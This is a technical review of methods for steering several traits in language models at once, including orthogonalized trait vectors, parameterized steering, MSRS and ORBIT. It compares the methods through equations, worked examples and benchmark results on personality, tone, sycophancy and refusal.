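*Activation-Space Personality Steering* measured the cosines between Llama-3-8B's vectors for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They ranged from −0.55 for agreeableness and neuroticism to 0.68 for extraversion and openness. Gram-Schmidt makes each vector orthogonal to all the vectors before it, so the losses accumulate. If openness came last of the five, its new vector would have a cosine of 0.65 with the original, compared with 0.73 if it were made orthogonal only to extraversion.

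Making all five directions strictly orthogonal reduced the correlations but caused "a substantial drop in steering efficacy". The paper gives no figures for the drop. It explains that the traits share components the model needs for coherent text, and that removing them pushes the steering directions away from the activations the model normally produces. The researchers settled on orthogonalizing only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Read literally, that rule applies only to extraversion and openness and excludes the pair at −0.55, which overlaps nearly as much but with the opposite sign.

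Some evidence supports leaving weak overlaps alone. Feng and colleagues steered with the "nervous" vector, which points partly in the same direction as "careless". At strength 2, the nervous score rose from 13.0 to 96.8 and the careless score from 2.8 to 18.2. The careless score rose 18% as much as the nervous score, and a user might well prefer that side effect to a weaker vector.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, followed up with figures. They steered one trait at a time in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, up and down, and had GPT-4o-mini rate all five traits from 1 to 5. They then compared the change in the intended trait with the largest change in any other. They tried Gram-Schmidt and symmetric orthogonalization, along with softer variants that remove only part of the overlap. These are averages over the five traits, ignoring the sign of the side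 effects:

| Vectors | Llama: intended change | Llama: largest side effect | Ministral: intended change | Ministral: largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.08 | 3.08 | 2.40 | 2.62 |
| Larger overlaps halved | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.54 | 2.50 |
| Symmetric | 3.14 | 2.86 | 2.34 | 2.24 |

With the original vectors, at least one unintended trait moved about as far as the intended one. Symmetric orthogonalization reduced this side effect by 7% in Llama and 15% in Ministral. Steering strength hardly changed, in contrast to the substantial drop reported earlier. But fluency declined, for example from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering openness up in Llama and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering it down. The baseline fluency scores come from the earlier study, so differences between the two setups may account for part of the decline.

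Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the model itself couples the traits. Geometry explains a little of the remaining side effect, because symmetric orthogonalization doesn't make a vector orthogonal to the other trait's original direction. For extraversion and openness, whose original vectors have a cosine of 0.68, each new vector would still have a cosine of 0.37 with the other trait's original vector. This nearly halves the overlap, but the side effects fell by far less than half.

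*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) avoids this objection. It studies cases in which steering toward one behavior also triggers another, and at every layer it subtracts from the steering vector its projection onto the other behavior's original direction. The steered behavior still appeared, but the other one did too, at rates of up to 60%, 70% and 80% in the three cases listed. A cosine of zero at the edited layer therefore leaves a good deal of interference, which must come from something that a single direction per behavior does not capture.

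Gram-Schmidt can only use the vectors as they were extracted. One response is to extract them one after another, so that each accounts for how the earlier ones change the model's activations. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) do this in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*. For each trait, they train a linear classifier to separate high from low examples and use its weights as the steering vector. The first classifier is trained on ordinary activations, and each later one is also trained on activations that the earlier vectors have shifted at randomly chosen strengths. Those shifts don't predict the new trait, so the classifier learns to ignore them, and its weights end up roughly orthogonal to the shift as it appears at the later layer.

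With this method, Llama-3-8B reached high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism together. At the same perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, the method also produced higher trait scores than chaining independently trained vectors. Hoppe and colleagues left the chained vectors out of the three-trait comparison because the text became incoherent before the trait scores changed. The model's responses were at most 20 tokens long, which is a lenient test of coherence. The order of the traits again matters, and changing an early vector means retraining every later one.

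### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tried mutual subtraction on two behaviors they call unsupported yielding and rational updating. A model yields when it drops a correct answer because the user pushes back without giving a reason, and it updates when it drops a wrong answer because the user supplies evidence. Developers want to reduce yielding without reducing updating, but standard methods against sycophancy often reduce both. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset, yielding fell by 32.9 points and updating by about 50.

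In the test, the model answers a question, and then the user either suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, or gives a note with supporting evidence. The yielding rate is the share of correct answers that become wrong under pressure. The updating rate is the share of wrong answers that the evidence corrects, measured separately for notes presented as a reference and notes presented as the user's own claim.

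The two steering vectors are the average changes in activation caused by pressure and by evidence, each compared with no second turn. On TruthfulQA, the cosine between them, averaged over layers, was between 0.54 and 0.71 in the four models tested. Some of that overlap may reflect only the presence of a second message, which both comparisons include, and removing that part should do no harm.

The steering trial used only TruthfulQA and tested 36 settings, which combined four models, three places to steer (a whole layer, selected attention heads or selected neurons) and three objectives (yielding alone, updating alone or both). A setting counted as selective if yielding did not rise and both updating rates improved. The number of selective settings was 5 without orthogonalization and 10 with it.

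Orthogonalization increased the number of selective settings overall, but the gain is fragile. The number rose from none to three in Llama-3.2-3B, from three to five in Gemma-3-4B and from none to one in Qwen3-8B, but fell from two to one in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma's best result came without orthogonalization. The test split has only 120 questions, and in Llama-3.2 each of the three new selective settings improved each updating rate by exactly one question. Ma and colleagues call the trial preliminary and its gains modest.

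Steering both behaviors at once did not benefit in either Llama model, where no joint setting was selective with or without orthogonalization. Algebra suggests why. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine $c$,

$$(u_1 - c\,u_2) + (u_2 - c\,u_1) = (1-c)(u_1+u_2)$$

$$(u_1 - c\,u_2) - (u_2 - c\,u_1) = (1+c)(u_1-u_2)$$

If the vectors have equal length and weight, orthogonalizing them before adding or subtracting them changes only the strength of the result, not its direction. In two of Llama-3.1's three joint settings, all three scores were identical with and without orthogonalization. Mutual subtraction can make steering with a single vector more selective, but it doesn't help when the vectors are combined with equal weights.

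### The steerable interval

Ogasawara and colleagues combine three changes to plain addition, which are easier to evaluate separately. The first standardizes the strength scale. Adding a CAA vector at strength 1 may push one attribute past its peak and another only halfway to it, so they measure each vector's useful range individually.

They steer at many strengths and record the average score at each. This is the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the answer that shows the behavior and for the other answer, averaged over the training questions. They then choose the interval $[A, B]$ around zero that minimizes

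$$\frac{|f_{\min} - f(A)| + |f_{\max} - f(B)|}{2} + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{f(B)-f(A)}{B-A}\right)$$

where $f$ is the average score and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are its lowest and highest values over the whole sweep. The left-hand term favors endpoints close to those extremes, and the right-hand term, with $\gamma = 0.1$, favors a steep climb between them. For power-seeking the curve was flat below about −0.6 and fell again above about 0.5. The endpoints −0.6 and 0.5 become the new −1 and +1.

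Unlike the group rescaling in the original CAA work, this sets each vector's strength independently of the other attributes. However, a strictly linear map sends 0 to the interval's midpoint, so with the paper's example of −0.8 to 1.3, a setting of 0 would still apply the vector with strength 0.25.

### Setting a position instead of pushing

Plain addition moves every token by the same amount, wherever it starts. Parameterized steering moves each token to the same place. Let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the mean activations of the examples with and without the attribute, and $u$ the steering vector scaled to length 1. For a strength $\alpha$ the target is a point on the line between the two means, and the edit moves the activation along $u$ until its projection matches the target's:

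$$t(\alpha) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\bar a + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\bar b, \qquad x' = x + \big(u\cdot(t(\alpha) - x)\big)\,u$$

Suppose the two means project to 6 and 2 along $u$. At strength 1, a token at 5 moves up by 1 and a token at 1 moves up by 5, so both end at 6. The edit therefore cannot overshoot along its own direction, and applying it twice is the same as applying it once. Plain addition would add the full difference of 4 to each token, leaving them at 9 and 5. Each token gets its own strength, as with MAT-Steer's gates, but the strength is calculated from a formula rather than learned. However, the edit removes all variation between tokens along $u$. A strength of 0 moves every token to the midpoint between the means, so an attribute that the user doesn't want to change has to be left out of the edit.

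For single attributes, this steered about as well as plain addition. When two attributes overlap and the edits are applied one after the other, the later edit changes the value the earlier one set. For example, if the vectors for power-seeking and coordination have a cosine of 0.87, setting power-seeking to +1 in a neutral activation moves the projection on coordination to 0.87. Setting coordination to −1 then requires a change of −1.87, which lowers power-seeking by 1.63 to −0.63, below its starting value.

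### Changing coordinates

To remove the dependence on order, Ogasawara and colleagues describe each activation by how much of each steering vector it contains. Put the $k$ unit steering vectors in the columns of a matrix $U$. Any activation then splits uniquely into

$$x = Uz + r$$

where $r$ is the part orthogonal to all the vectors and $z$ is a list of $k$ coefficients, one per attribute. Completing $U$ to a square matrix and multiplying $x$ by its inverse gives $z$, though the paper's efficient version needs to invert only a $k \times k$ matrix. Each steering vector $u_j$ becomes a coordinate axis of its own, so the axes are orthogonal in the new space by construction. The method edits the coefficients and then converts back, with $r$ unchanged. The only requirement is that no steering vector be a combination of the others, although nearly parallel vectors magnify noise in the coefficients,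 by a factor of up to 2.8 at a cosine of 0.87 and 10 at 0.99.

The change of coordinates does nothing by itself. Suppose someone adds an amount $\delta_j$ to each coefficient and converts back:

$$x' = U(z+\delta) + r = x + \sum_j \delta_j u_j$$

This is plain addition with strengths $\delta_j$. Making the new axes orthogonal makes no difference, because converting back restores the original overlapping vectors. Any advantage over plain addition must come from the choice of $\delta_j$.

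In the full method, orthogonal parameterized steering, the user sets every coefficient to a target $t_j$. The edit is then $\sum_j (t_j - z_j)\,u_j$, which is plain addition, except that the method computes the strengths for each token from all the vectors jointly. The paper proves that the order of the attributes no longer matters.

The paper also reports one result for an additive variant. Its appendix mentions that an additive update of the coefficients is possible but doesn't give the step size. The natural choice, the distance between the two class means in the new coordinates, would give the same update as plain addition, because the difference between the means is a multiple of $u_j$ alone and so has the same length in both coordinate systems. Any difference from plain addition must therefore come from another step size, which a user could have chosen without changing coordinates.

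The method also guarantees separation only between the coefficients. Changing the power coefficient doesn't change the coordination coefficient, but it still moves the activation along the power vector, so the projection on the coordination vector shifts by 0.87 of the move. Keeping that projection fixed would require moving the activation along the power vector minus its component along the coordination vector. The following table compares the outcomes for the request above, power at +1 and coordination at −1 from a neutral start.

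| Edit | Projection on power | Projection on coordination | Length of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set power, then coordination | −0.63 | −1 | 1.1 |
| Set both coefficients jointly | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.5 |
| Set both projections jointly | 1 | −1 | 3.9 |

Setting the coefficients puts both attributes on the right side, but the overlap cancels most of each push, as in plain addition. Setting the projections produces the requested values at the edited layer, but it moves the activation nearly eight times as far, which risks over-steering. Ogasawara and colleagues set the coefficients, the gentler option. Which method controls the output better depends on whether later layers respond to the projection on an attribute's direction, which the paper doesn't test.

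### Sensitivity and range

The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and two measures. Sensitivity is how much the score for one trait varies as the strength of a second trait goes from −2 to 2 (a standard deviation, averaged over the strengths of the measured trait). Lower is better. Range is the difference between the highest and lowest score that the measured trait can reach between strengths −1 and +1 while the second trait stays fixed. Higher is better. The two belong together, since a method that did nothing would have a sensitivity of zero. These are averages over pairs with cosines from 0.62 to 0.87:

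| Method | Sensitivity | Range, other trait at −1 | Range, other trait at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.508 | 1.550 | 1.794 |
| Positions set one after the other | 0.975 or 0.355 | 3.221 | 3.040 |
| Positions set jointly | 0.827 | 3.221 | 3.511 |

Joint setting cut sensitivity by 45% and roughly doubled the range, so the drop in interference didn't come from weaker steering. Most of the improvement over plain addition comes from setting positions, while orthogonalization mainly shares the interference equally between the traits. In the middle row, where the researchers set positions one after the other, sensitivity was 0.975 if the measured trait went first and 0.355 if it went second. The average over the two traits in a pair is 0.665, lower than the joint method's 0.827. The range is the same as the joint method's with the other trait at −1 and 0.47 lower with it at +1.

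When the measured trait is steered second, its projection at that layer exactly matches the target regardless of the other trait's setting. The remaining sensitivity of 0.355 must therefore come from the rest of the edit and how later layers respond to it.

Sensitivity also fell on pairs with almost no overlap to remove. Wealth-seeking and myopia have a cosine of 0.028, yet wealth's sensitivity to myopia dropped from 0.571 to 0.223 and myopia's sensitivity to wealth from 0.316 to 0.102, which are larger relative drops than on the overlapping pairs. Smaller steps are a plausible reason. Going from −1 to +1 takes a parameterized edit from one class mean to the other, while plain addition covers twice that distance before the steerable interval is chosen. If a unit of strength moves activations half as far, the second trait should disturb the measured one about half as much. The steerable intervals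 change these distances, so the factor in the experiments may not be two. Myopia's range also shrank, from 2.018 to 1.311 with wealth at −1, as expected with smaller steps.

Step size could also explain part of the wider range on overlapping pairs. Each vector's interval ends near its peak, so adding two vectors with a cosine of 0.87, both at full strength, pushes far beyond it. Smaller steps would avoid this. The paper doesn't include a control with plain addition at half strength, which would separate the effect of smaller steps from that of setting positions.

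The advantage was less consistent in Qwen3-8B. Across six comparisons with a mean cosine of 0.80, the joint method had a larger average range than plain addition when the other trait was at −1 (0.693 against 0.540) but a smaller one when it was at +1 (0.382 against 0.616). The appendix describes the joint method's range as substantially higher than the non-orthogonal baseline's, but the averages support this only when the other trait is at −1.

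Ogasawara and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate the behaviors in open-ended answers from 0 to 10. The joint method's range was 15% larger than plain addition's with the other trait at −1 and 18% larger with it at +1, much less than the doubling on multiple-choice questions. Setting positions one after the other had matched or nearly matched the joint method on multiple choice, but it had almost no effect on open-ended text, with ranges of 0.09 and 0.16. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. None of these scores measures coherence, so the experiments don't show whether the gains make the text less fluent.

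### Warmth without sycophancy

Ogasawara and colleagues also applied their method to the model that should be warm but not sycophantic, where plain addition had lowered warmth from 61.5 to 30.0. The additive variant raised warmth to 42.0 and the full method to 43.0. Sycophancy was 51.5 with all three methods, so the extra warmth did not increase it. The full method recovered 13 of the 31.5 points lost, but the additive variant recovered 12, and if it is additive in the sense above, plain addition with better-chosen strengths would recover the same 12.

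The remaining gap of 18.5 points is consistent with the geometry. The method still moves activations along the original sycophancy vector, and subtracting that vector lowers warmth even when nothing else is steered. This move doesn't change the warmth coefficient, but it can still change the projection on warmth.

Ogasawara and colleagues attribute the gap to the data and the model. Some training examples show both traits, although the datasets were meant to isolate one, and hardly any examples fall in the warm, non-sycophantic region, even after orthogonalization. Their checks suggest that the warmth examples are not the main cause. They built 1,000 sets of responses with fixed content and a tone that varies from very cold to very warm. In the 503 sets where a correct answer had to contradict the user, no response endorsed the user's mistake at any level of warmth. The sycophancy examples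 are a likelier source, because an answer that agrees with the user often sounds friendly too. Length is another possible confound, since the warmest response was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of the sets.

The appendix reports that the average activations for high sycophancy and low warmth remain close together after orthogonalization, and presents this as consistent with the model losing warmth when steered away from sycophancy. Taken at face value, though, this closeness implies that steering away from sycophancy should have made the model warmer.

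## Steering inside a shared subspace: MSRS and ORBIT

Orthogonalization leaves each attribute with a single direction, so whatever two attributes have in common must go to one of them, get split between them or disappear. A subspace, the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions, can represent more than a single direction can. MSRS (Multi-Subspace Representation Steering) gives the common part its own subspace and trains the edit. ORBIT, which needs no training, builds one subspace that covers all the requested attributes and rotates the part of each activation that lies inside it.

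### How MSRS divides activation space

In *MSRS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build on representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which trains a small edit to a model's activations and leaves the weights alone. ReFT learns $r$ orthogonal directions, the rows of a matrix $R$, and changes the activation's coordinates along them:

$$h' = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

Here $Rh$ gives the activation's current coordinates in the subspace, and $Wh + b$ gives their target values. The edit leaves everything outside the subspace unchanged. Like the parameterized steering of Ogasawara and colleagues, it moves the activation to a target position instead of shifting it by a fixed amount, but here the target is learned and varies from token to token.

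When there are several attributes, ReFT trains them all in the same $r$ directions, so they interfere with each other. *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-Tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) introduced CS-ReFT, which gives each task its own subspace and combines the subspaces with a small router. With CS-ReFT, Llama-2-7B reached a 93.94% win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 86.30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The method trained only 0.0098% as many parameters as the model has. Jiang and colleagues object that equal-sized subspaces give simple attributes too much room and complex ones too little, and that separate subspaces ignore what attributes share.

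MSRS finds the shared subspace by averaging the activations of each attribute's examples and running a singular value decomposition (SVD) on the resulting vectors. An SVD finds orthogonal directions, ordered by how much of the whole set each one captures, and gives each a singular value that measures this amount. The shared subspace consists of the fewest leading directions whose singular values reach a fixed fraction of the total. The first version of the paper set that fraction at 90%, and a 2026 revision uses 60%.

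Suppose activations have three entries, and the mean activations for two attributes are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). The leading singular direction of these means points along (6, 1, 1), with a singular value of 4.36, and the other points along (0, 1, −1), with a singular value of 1. The leading direction accounts for 81% of the sum of the singular values, so under the 60% rule it forms the shared subspace by itself. Subtracting each mean's projection onto this subspace leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) for the first attribute and (0, −0.5, 0.5) for the second.

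Each attribute's private subspace comes from another SVD, run on what remains of its activations after subtracting their projections onto the shared subspace and the private subspaces of all earlier attributes. In the example, both remainders lie on the same line. That line becomes part of the first attribute's private subspace, so nothing remains of the second attribute's mean. The second attribute's private subspace can then come only from how its individual examples differ from their average. The order of the attributes therefore matters, as it does in Gram-Schmidt.

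An attribute's subspace is supposed to be larger when its remaining activations spread over more directions, because it then takes more directions to reach the required fraction. The formulas in the first version could give only one direction per attribute, because they applied the second SVD to what remained of a single mean vector. The revision uses up to 1,000 separate activations per attribute, so the sizes can differ.

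The fraction rule can also classify directions as shared when the attributes have almost nothing in common. For two equally long vectors, a single direction reaches 60% only if their cosine is above about 0.385, so if the attributes are nearly orthogonal, the rule counts both directions as shared. This may rarely happen, because MSRS uses average activations rather than differences between good and bad examples. Activations for any two kinds of text tend to have a large part in common, which would give their averages a high cosine. But then the shared subspace may mostly reflect what all text has in common, and only partly what links, say, truthfulness and fairness.

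### Learned weights and chosen tokens

MSRS adds a weight between 0 and 1 for each direction of the subspace:

$$h' = h + R^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(m(h))\,(Wh + b - Rh)$$

A small network computes the weights $m(h)$ from the token's activation. A weight of 0 leaves a coordinate unchanged, and a weight of 1 replaces it with the learned target. By default, the network produces one weight per block, so it can switch a whole private subspace on or off.

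Training minimizes the model's prediction error on the examples plus two penalties. One keeps $R$ close to the directions that the SVDs found. The other pulls the weights toward 1 for the shared subspace and the private subspace of the example's attribute, and toward 0 for all other private subspaces. Each training example has one attribute, so MSRS learns to pick the right private subspace for the input. It isn't trained to combine attributes in a single answer, such as one that is both casual and empathetic. Like MAT-Steer, MSRS has no separate strength setting for each attribute and must be retrained to add an attribute. For three attributes, extraction took about 15 minutes and training about half an hour on a single older GPU.

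The last component of MSRS chooses which token to edit. For each attribute, MSRS projects every token's activation onto that attribute's subspace and edits the token with the longest projection. Edits for different attributes can then fall on different tokens, which should reduce interference. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, choosing the token this way instead of always editing the last one raised a TruthfulQA score that allows several correct answers from 52.7 to 56.3, and accuracy on BBQ, the test for stereotypes, from 64.6% to 65.5%. But the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 36% to 32%, and the rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 52.9% to 51.1%. Qwen2-7B also gained on truthfulness and lost on instruction following. The choice of token thus trades performance on one attribute for performance on another at least as much as it removes interference. The rule also favors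 tokens with long activations, since it compares the lengths of projections rather than angles.

### What MSRS gains, and how fast it fades

Jiang and colleagues trained MSRS on attributes that they expected to conflict: truthfulness with lack of bias, instruction following with refusal of harmful requests, and helpfulness with coherence and brevity. These are the results for Mistral-7B, in percent, averaged over three training runs:

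| | TruthfulQA, one correct answer | BBQ accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 18.8 | 61.4 | 14 | 63.1 |
| CAA | 28.8 | 64.6 | 22 | 66.3 |
| MAT-Steer | 25.5 | 63.1 | 19 | 64.4 |
| ReFT | 30.1 | 61.4 | 32 | 66.8 |
| CS-ReFT | 29.5 | 63.8 | 31 | 65.9 |
| MSRS | 31.3 | 64.4 | 38 | 69.3 |

MSRS has the best score in three columns and is 0.2 points behind CAA on BBQ, well within the variation between runs. The most informative comparison is with ReFT, which makes the same kind of edit without dividing the space, and MSRS beats it by 1.2 to 6 points. Each of these benchmarks grades only one attribute, though, so a method can do well by switching between attributes from one question to the next. The HelpSteer test grades three qualities of the same answer, and the gains there were small. Helpfulness rose from 3.75 to 3.82 on a scale from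 0 to 4, coherence rose from 3.92 to 3.93, and verbosity fell from 2.36 to 2.21. In a later HelpSteer comparison by Ghasemi and colleagues, MSRS lowered both helpfulness and coherence.

An ablation in Llama-3-8B shows more directly the effect of dividing the space. "One space" trains all attributes in an undivided subspace, and the variant in the last row gives each direction its own weight instead of one weight per block.

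| | TruthfulQA, one correct answer | BBQ accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.6 | 60.8 | 12 | 49.1 |
| One space | 29.6 | 63.7 | 30 | 45.1 |
| MSRS, weight per block | 32.5 | 62.7 | 36 | 52.9 |
| MSRS, weight per direction | 33.5 | 64.6 | 35 | 52.7 |

In the undivided space, the model got better at following instructions but, as one would expect, worse at refusing harmful ones. With separate blocks, it improved at both. The evidence for separate blocks is weaker on TruthfulQA and BBQ, where training in one space left truthfulness unchanged and beat the default MSRS on bias. Finer weights helped in Llama but not in Qwen2-7B, where they returned the first-column score to the unsteered level.

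Jiang and colleagues also varied how many of a fixed number of directions go to the shared subspace. Having some shared directions worked better than having none, and better than not dividing the directions into shared and private subspaces. The best share was around 30% of 8 directions and 20% of 12, or about two directions in both cases. With larger shares, the private subspaces shrank and performance fell.

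The most useful experiment for measuring interference trained MSRS on one to ten attributes at a time, with random companions for each attribute. It provides the comparison with single-attribute steering that Nguyen and colleagues left out for MAT-Steer. The table shows how much of the gain from training on one attribute alone survived in larger sets:

| Attributes trained together | TruthfulQA | BBQ | AlpacaEval | Refusal |
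|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 104% | 96% |
| 3 | 43% | 99% | 109% | 102% |
| 5 | 31% | 42% | 61% | 67% |
| 7 | 27% | 38% | 9% | 48% |
| 10 | 5% | −41% | −17% | 30% |

With two attributes, MSRS shows almost no interference by this measure. With five, it loses at least a third of every gain, and with ten, bias and instruction following are worse than in the unsteered model. Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline to the shared subspace, where strong attributes such as refusal and writing style dominate weaker ones. If so, the same subspace that helps MSRS steer two attributes together causes interference when it steers ten.

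They also tested another source of interference, contaminated training data, by mixing examples selected for coherence into a dataset meant to teach helpfulness. The gain in helpfulness held at 12.5% until coherence examples made up 55% of the mixture, dropped sharply at about 61%, and was 1.5% at 80%. This suggests that a moderate share of mislabeled or irrelevant examples does little harm. The result is less relevant to a dataset like the one for coordination between AIs, because each example in this test came from a set built to isolate one quality, while a single answer in the coordination dataset can show both coordination and a desire for power.

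### ORBIT, step by step

ORBIT extends *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025), which steers one attribute at a time. *Angular Steering* picks a plane in activation space, spanned by the attribute's direction and a second, perpendicular axis. It then rotates the part of the activation that lies in this plane to a chosen angle and leaves the rest unchanged. The rotation preserves the activation's length. This suits current models, which rescale activations to a standard size before each processing step, so that direction carries most of the information.

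Ghasemi and colleagues generalize this to $K$ attributes. For each attribute $k$, they compute two axes. The main axis $b_k$ is the CAA vector scaled to length 1. The second is the direction in which the differences within individual pairs of examples vary most around their average, made orthogonal to $b_k$.

They then stack all $2K$ axes and use an SVD to get an orthonormal basis $E$ for their span. Unlike MSRS, ORBIT keeps every direction except those that are almost exact combinations of the others. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that the SVD helps with correlated attributes, because it gathers what they share into the leading directions and the rotation then acts on that part only once. But the edit depends on $E$ only through the projection $EE^\top h$, which is the same for every orthonormal basis of the subspace, so Gram-Schmidt would give identical steering.

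At each token, ORBIT measures how far the activation already points along each main axis, and opens a gate for every attribute whose projection is negative:

$$s_k = w_k\,(h\cdot b_k), \qquad g_k = \max(0, -s_k)$$

The user sets $w_k$ to 1 to strengthen an attribute and to −1 to suppress it. (The full gate also subtracts a threshold, taken as zero here.) Unlike MAT-Steer's gates, these gates need no training, because the attribute's direction serves as the classifier.

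The open gates determine one combined target direction of length 1:

$$t = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k b_k}{\left\lVert \sum_k w_k g_k b_k \right\rVert}$$

Finally ORBIT splits the activation into the part inside the subspace, $h_{\text{in}} = EE^\top h$, and the rest. It replaces the inside part with a vector of the same length that points along the target:

$$h' = (h - h_{\text{in}}) + \lVert h_{\text{in}}\rVert\, t$$

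If no gate is open, the activation passes through unchanged.

The rotation limits over-steering by construction, because it cannot move an activation by more than twice the length of $h_{\text{in}}$, no matter how many attributes are active. It is also less sensitive to overlap between attributes. If two attributes with cosine $c$ need the same amount of correction, each gets a projection of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ times the length of $h_{\text{in}}$. That is 0.52 for "concise" and "expert", with a cosine of −0.45, and 0.85 for "casual" and "empathetic", with a cosine of 0.46. For the same pairs, plain addition gave 0.55 and 1.46 of the intended push, a much wider gap.

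The length of $h_{\text{in}}$ is also a limitation, because a token with only a small part in the subspace has little to rotate. ORBIT therefore has an optional boost, applied after the rotation:

$$h' \leftarrow h' + \alpha \sum_k w_k g_k \delta_k$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the average difference for attribute $k$, projected onto the attribute's plane. The average difference already lies along the plane's main axis, so the projection changes nothing and $\delta_k$ is the CAA vector. The boost is plain addition with a separate strength for each token, so it no longer preserves the activation's length. The vectors also keep their unequal lengths, although the gates moderate the effect.

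### One token through ORBIT

The rotation can remove an attribute that a token already has. For example, two attributes that are both to be strengthened might have orthogonal main axes, and a token's component in the subspace might be (1, −1). This component points toward the first attribute and away from the second. The gates are $g_1 = \max(0, -1) = 0$ and $g_2 = \max(0, 1) = 1$, so the target is (0, 1). The rotation turns the whole component, which has length 1.41, to the target direction, giving (0, 1.41). The second attribute is now present, but the first is gone. This follows from the published equations, in which the target includes only the attributes whose gates are open. Flipping only the second coordinate would have given (1, 1), which has the same length and contains both attributes.

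The table shows three more tokens under the same equations.

| Before | Gates | After |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3) | 1 and 3 | (1, 3) |
| (3, 0.1) | 0 and 0 | (3, 0.1) |
| (3, −0.1) | 0 and 0.1 | (0, 3.0) |

When both attributes are missing, ORBIT repairs both, and the one that was further off ends up stronger. The last two rows are more troubling, because their tokens are nearly identical but ORBIT leaves one alone and moves the other by 4.3. This happens because, when only one gate is open, scaling the target to length 1 discards the gate's size, which then affects only the boost.

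Overlap between the axes makes the loss worse. The "concise" and "expert" axes have a cosine of −0.45, so turning a token fully toward "concise" gives it a negative projection on "expert", even if that projection started out positive.

ORBIT edits activations twice in every layer, so later gates might be expected to restore what an earlier rotation removed. What they can do depends on where the edits take place. Vu and Nguyen edit the output of the normalization step that precedes each attention and feed-forward step, and ORBIT does the same. A layer computes

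$$h_{\text{next}} = h + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h))$$

and then does the same with the feed-forward step. The edit changes only the normalized copy that the attention step reads. The original $h$ skips past it unedited, with the first attribute's component intact.

The damage is therefore milder than (0, 1.41) suggests, since the first attribute remains in the running activation and can still affect the output. However, the first attribute's gate at the next steered step is computed from this running activation, so it stays shut while the attribute is present. If the second attribute is still missing, the next rotation removes the first attribute from the next normalized copy as well. The first gate opens only once the accumulated outputs of the steered steps have pushed the attribute's projection below zero, so a decline from strong to barely positive triggers no correction. Once the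 gate opens, the target contains both attributes, in proportion to how much each is lacking. A negative threshold would open the gates earlier, but it would also edit tokens that need no help.

### Geometric gain and the two benchmarks

Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on two sets of questions. ToneBank has 1,184 questions, each answerable in any of five tones: expert, cautious, empathetic, casual or concise. TraitFactory, which they created, has 1,077 questions in 20 categories, such as workplace ethics and relationship advice, where the speaker's personality would naturally show. It covers 13 traits, with five system prompts for each trait and five for its opposite. The steering directions come from the activations these prompts produce. The main experiments use deception, evil, empathy, humor and sycophancy.

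GPT-4o-mini rated each target attribute from 0 to 10 and coherence from 0 to 100. An average rating can rise even when a method improves one attribute and worsens another, so Ghasemi and colleagues also report geometric gain. It combines the changes in all the target attributes, relative to the unsteered model, into one number that is positive only if they all improve. The table compares CAA, which amounts to plain addition when there are two or more attributes, with ORBIT. Each cell gives CAA's gain and then ORBIT's, and $K$ is the number of attributes.

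| Model | Benchmark | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | ToneBank | 2.52 / 2.76 | 0.44 / 0.81 | −0.13 / 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TraitFactory | 2.30 / 4.36 | 0.49 / 2.32 | 0.11 / 0.99 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | ToneBank | 3.31 / 3.30 | 1.18 / 1.42 | −0.02 / 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TraitFactory | 2.84 / 3.13 | 0.23 / 1.29 | 0.06 / 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ToneBank | 2.54 / 2.94 | 0.26 / 0.92 | −0.07 / 0.24 |
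| Llama-3.1-8B | TraitFactory | 1.83 / 2.52 | 0.99 / 1.67 | 0.99 / 1.22 |

ORBIT scores higher in 17 of the 18 comparisons and 0.01 lower in the other. Its lead is largest on the traits in Llama-3.2-3B, where it scores 4.36 against 2.30 for single traits and 2.32 against 0.49 for pairs. For the pairs, ORBIT raised the average rating from 1.76 to 4.03, while plain addition raised it to 2.50, at nearly equal coherence (89.0 and 88.0, against 93.3 unsteered).

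In the same results for Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT lost less of its effect than plain addition as traits were added. It raised the trait rating above the unsteered model's by 2.56 points for single traits, 2.27 for pairs and 1.83 for triples, so it kept 89% of its single-trait effect for pairs and 71% for triples. Plain addition raised the rating by 1.26, 0.74 and 0.41 points, keeping 59% and 33%. These percentages are approximate because the unsteered rating itself rises with $K$, from 1.43 to 1.92. The unsteered text does not depend on $K$, so the rise must come from the choice of trait combinations or from how the judge rates several traits at once.

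Results for three tones are much weaker. The gain of 0.02 in Llama-3.2-3B is effectively zero, and in the other two models plain addition had a slightly higher average rating than ORBIT. An average can rise even when some attributes do not improve, so the positive gains do not confirm Ghasemi and colleagues' claim that all targeted attributes improve together. For three tones in Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest attribute scored 0.99 points lower than in the unsteered model, the same drop as with plain addition. Across the three models, only 39% to 48% of the targeted tones improved in a typical answer.

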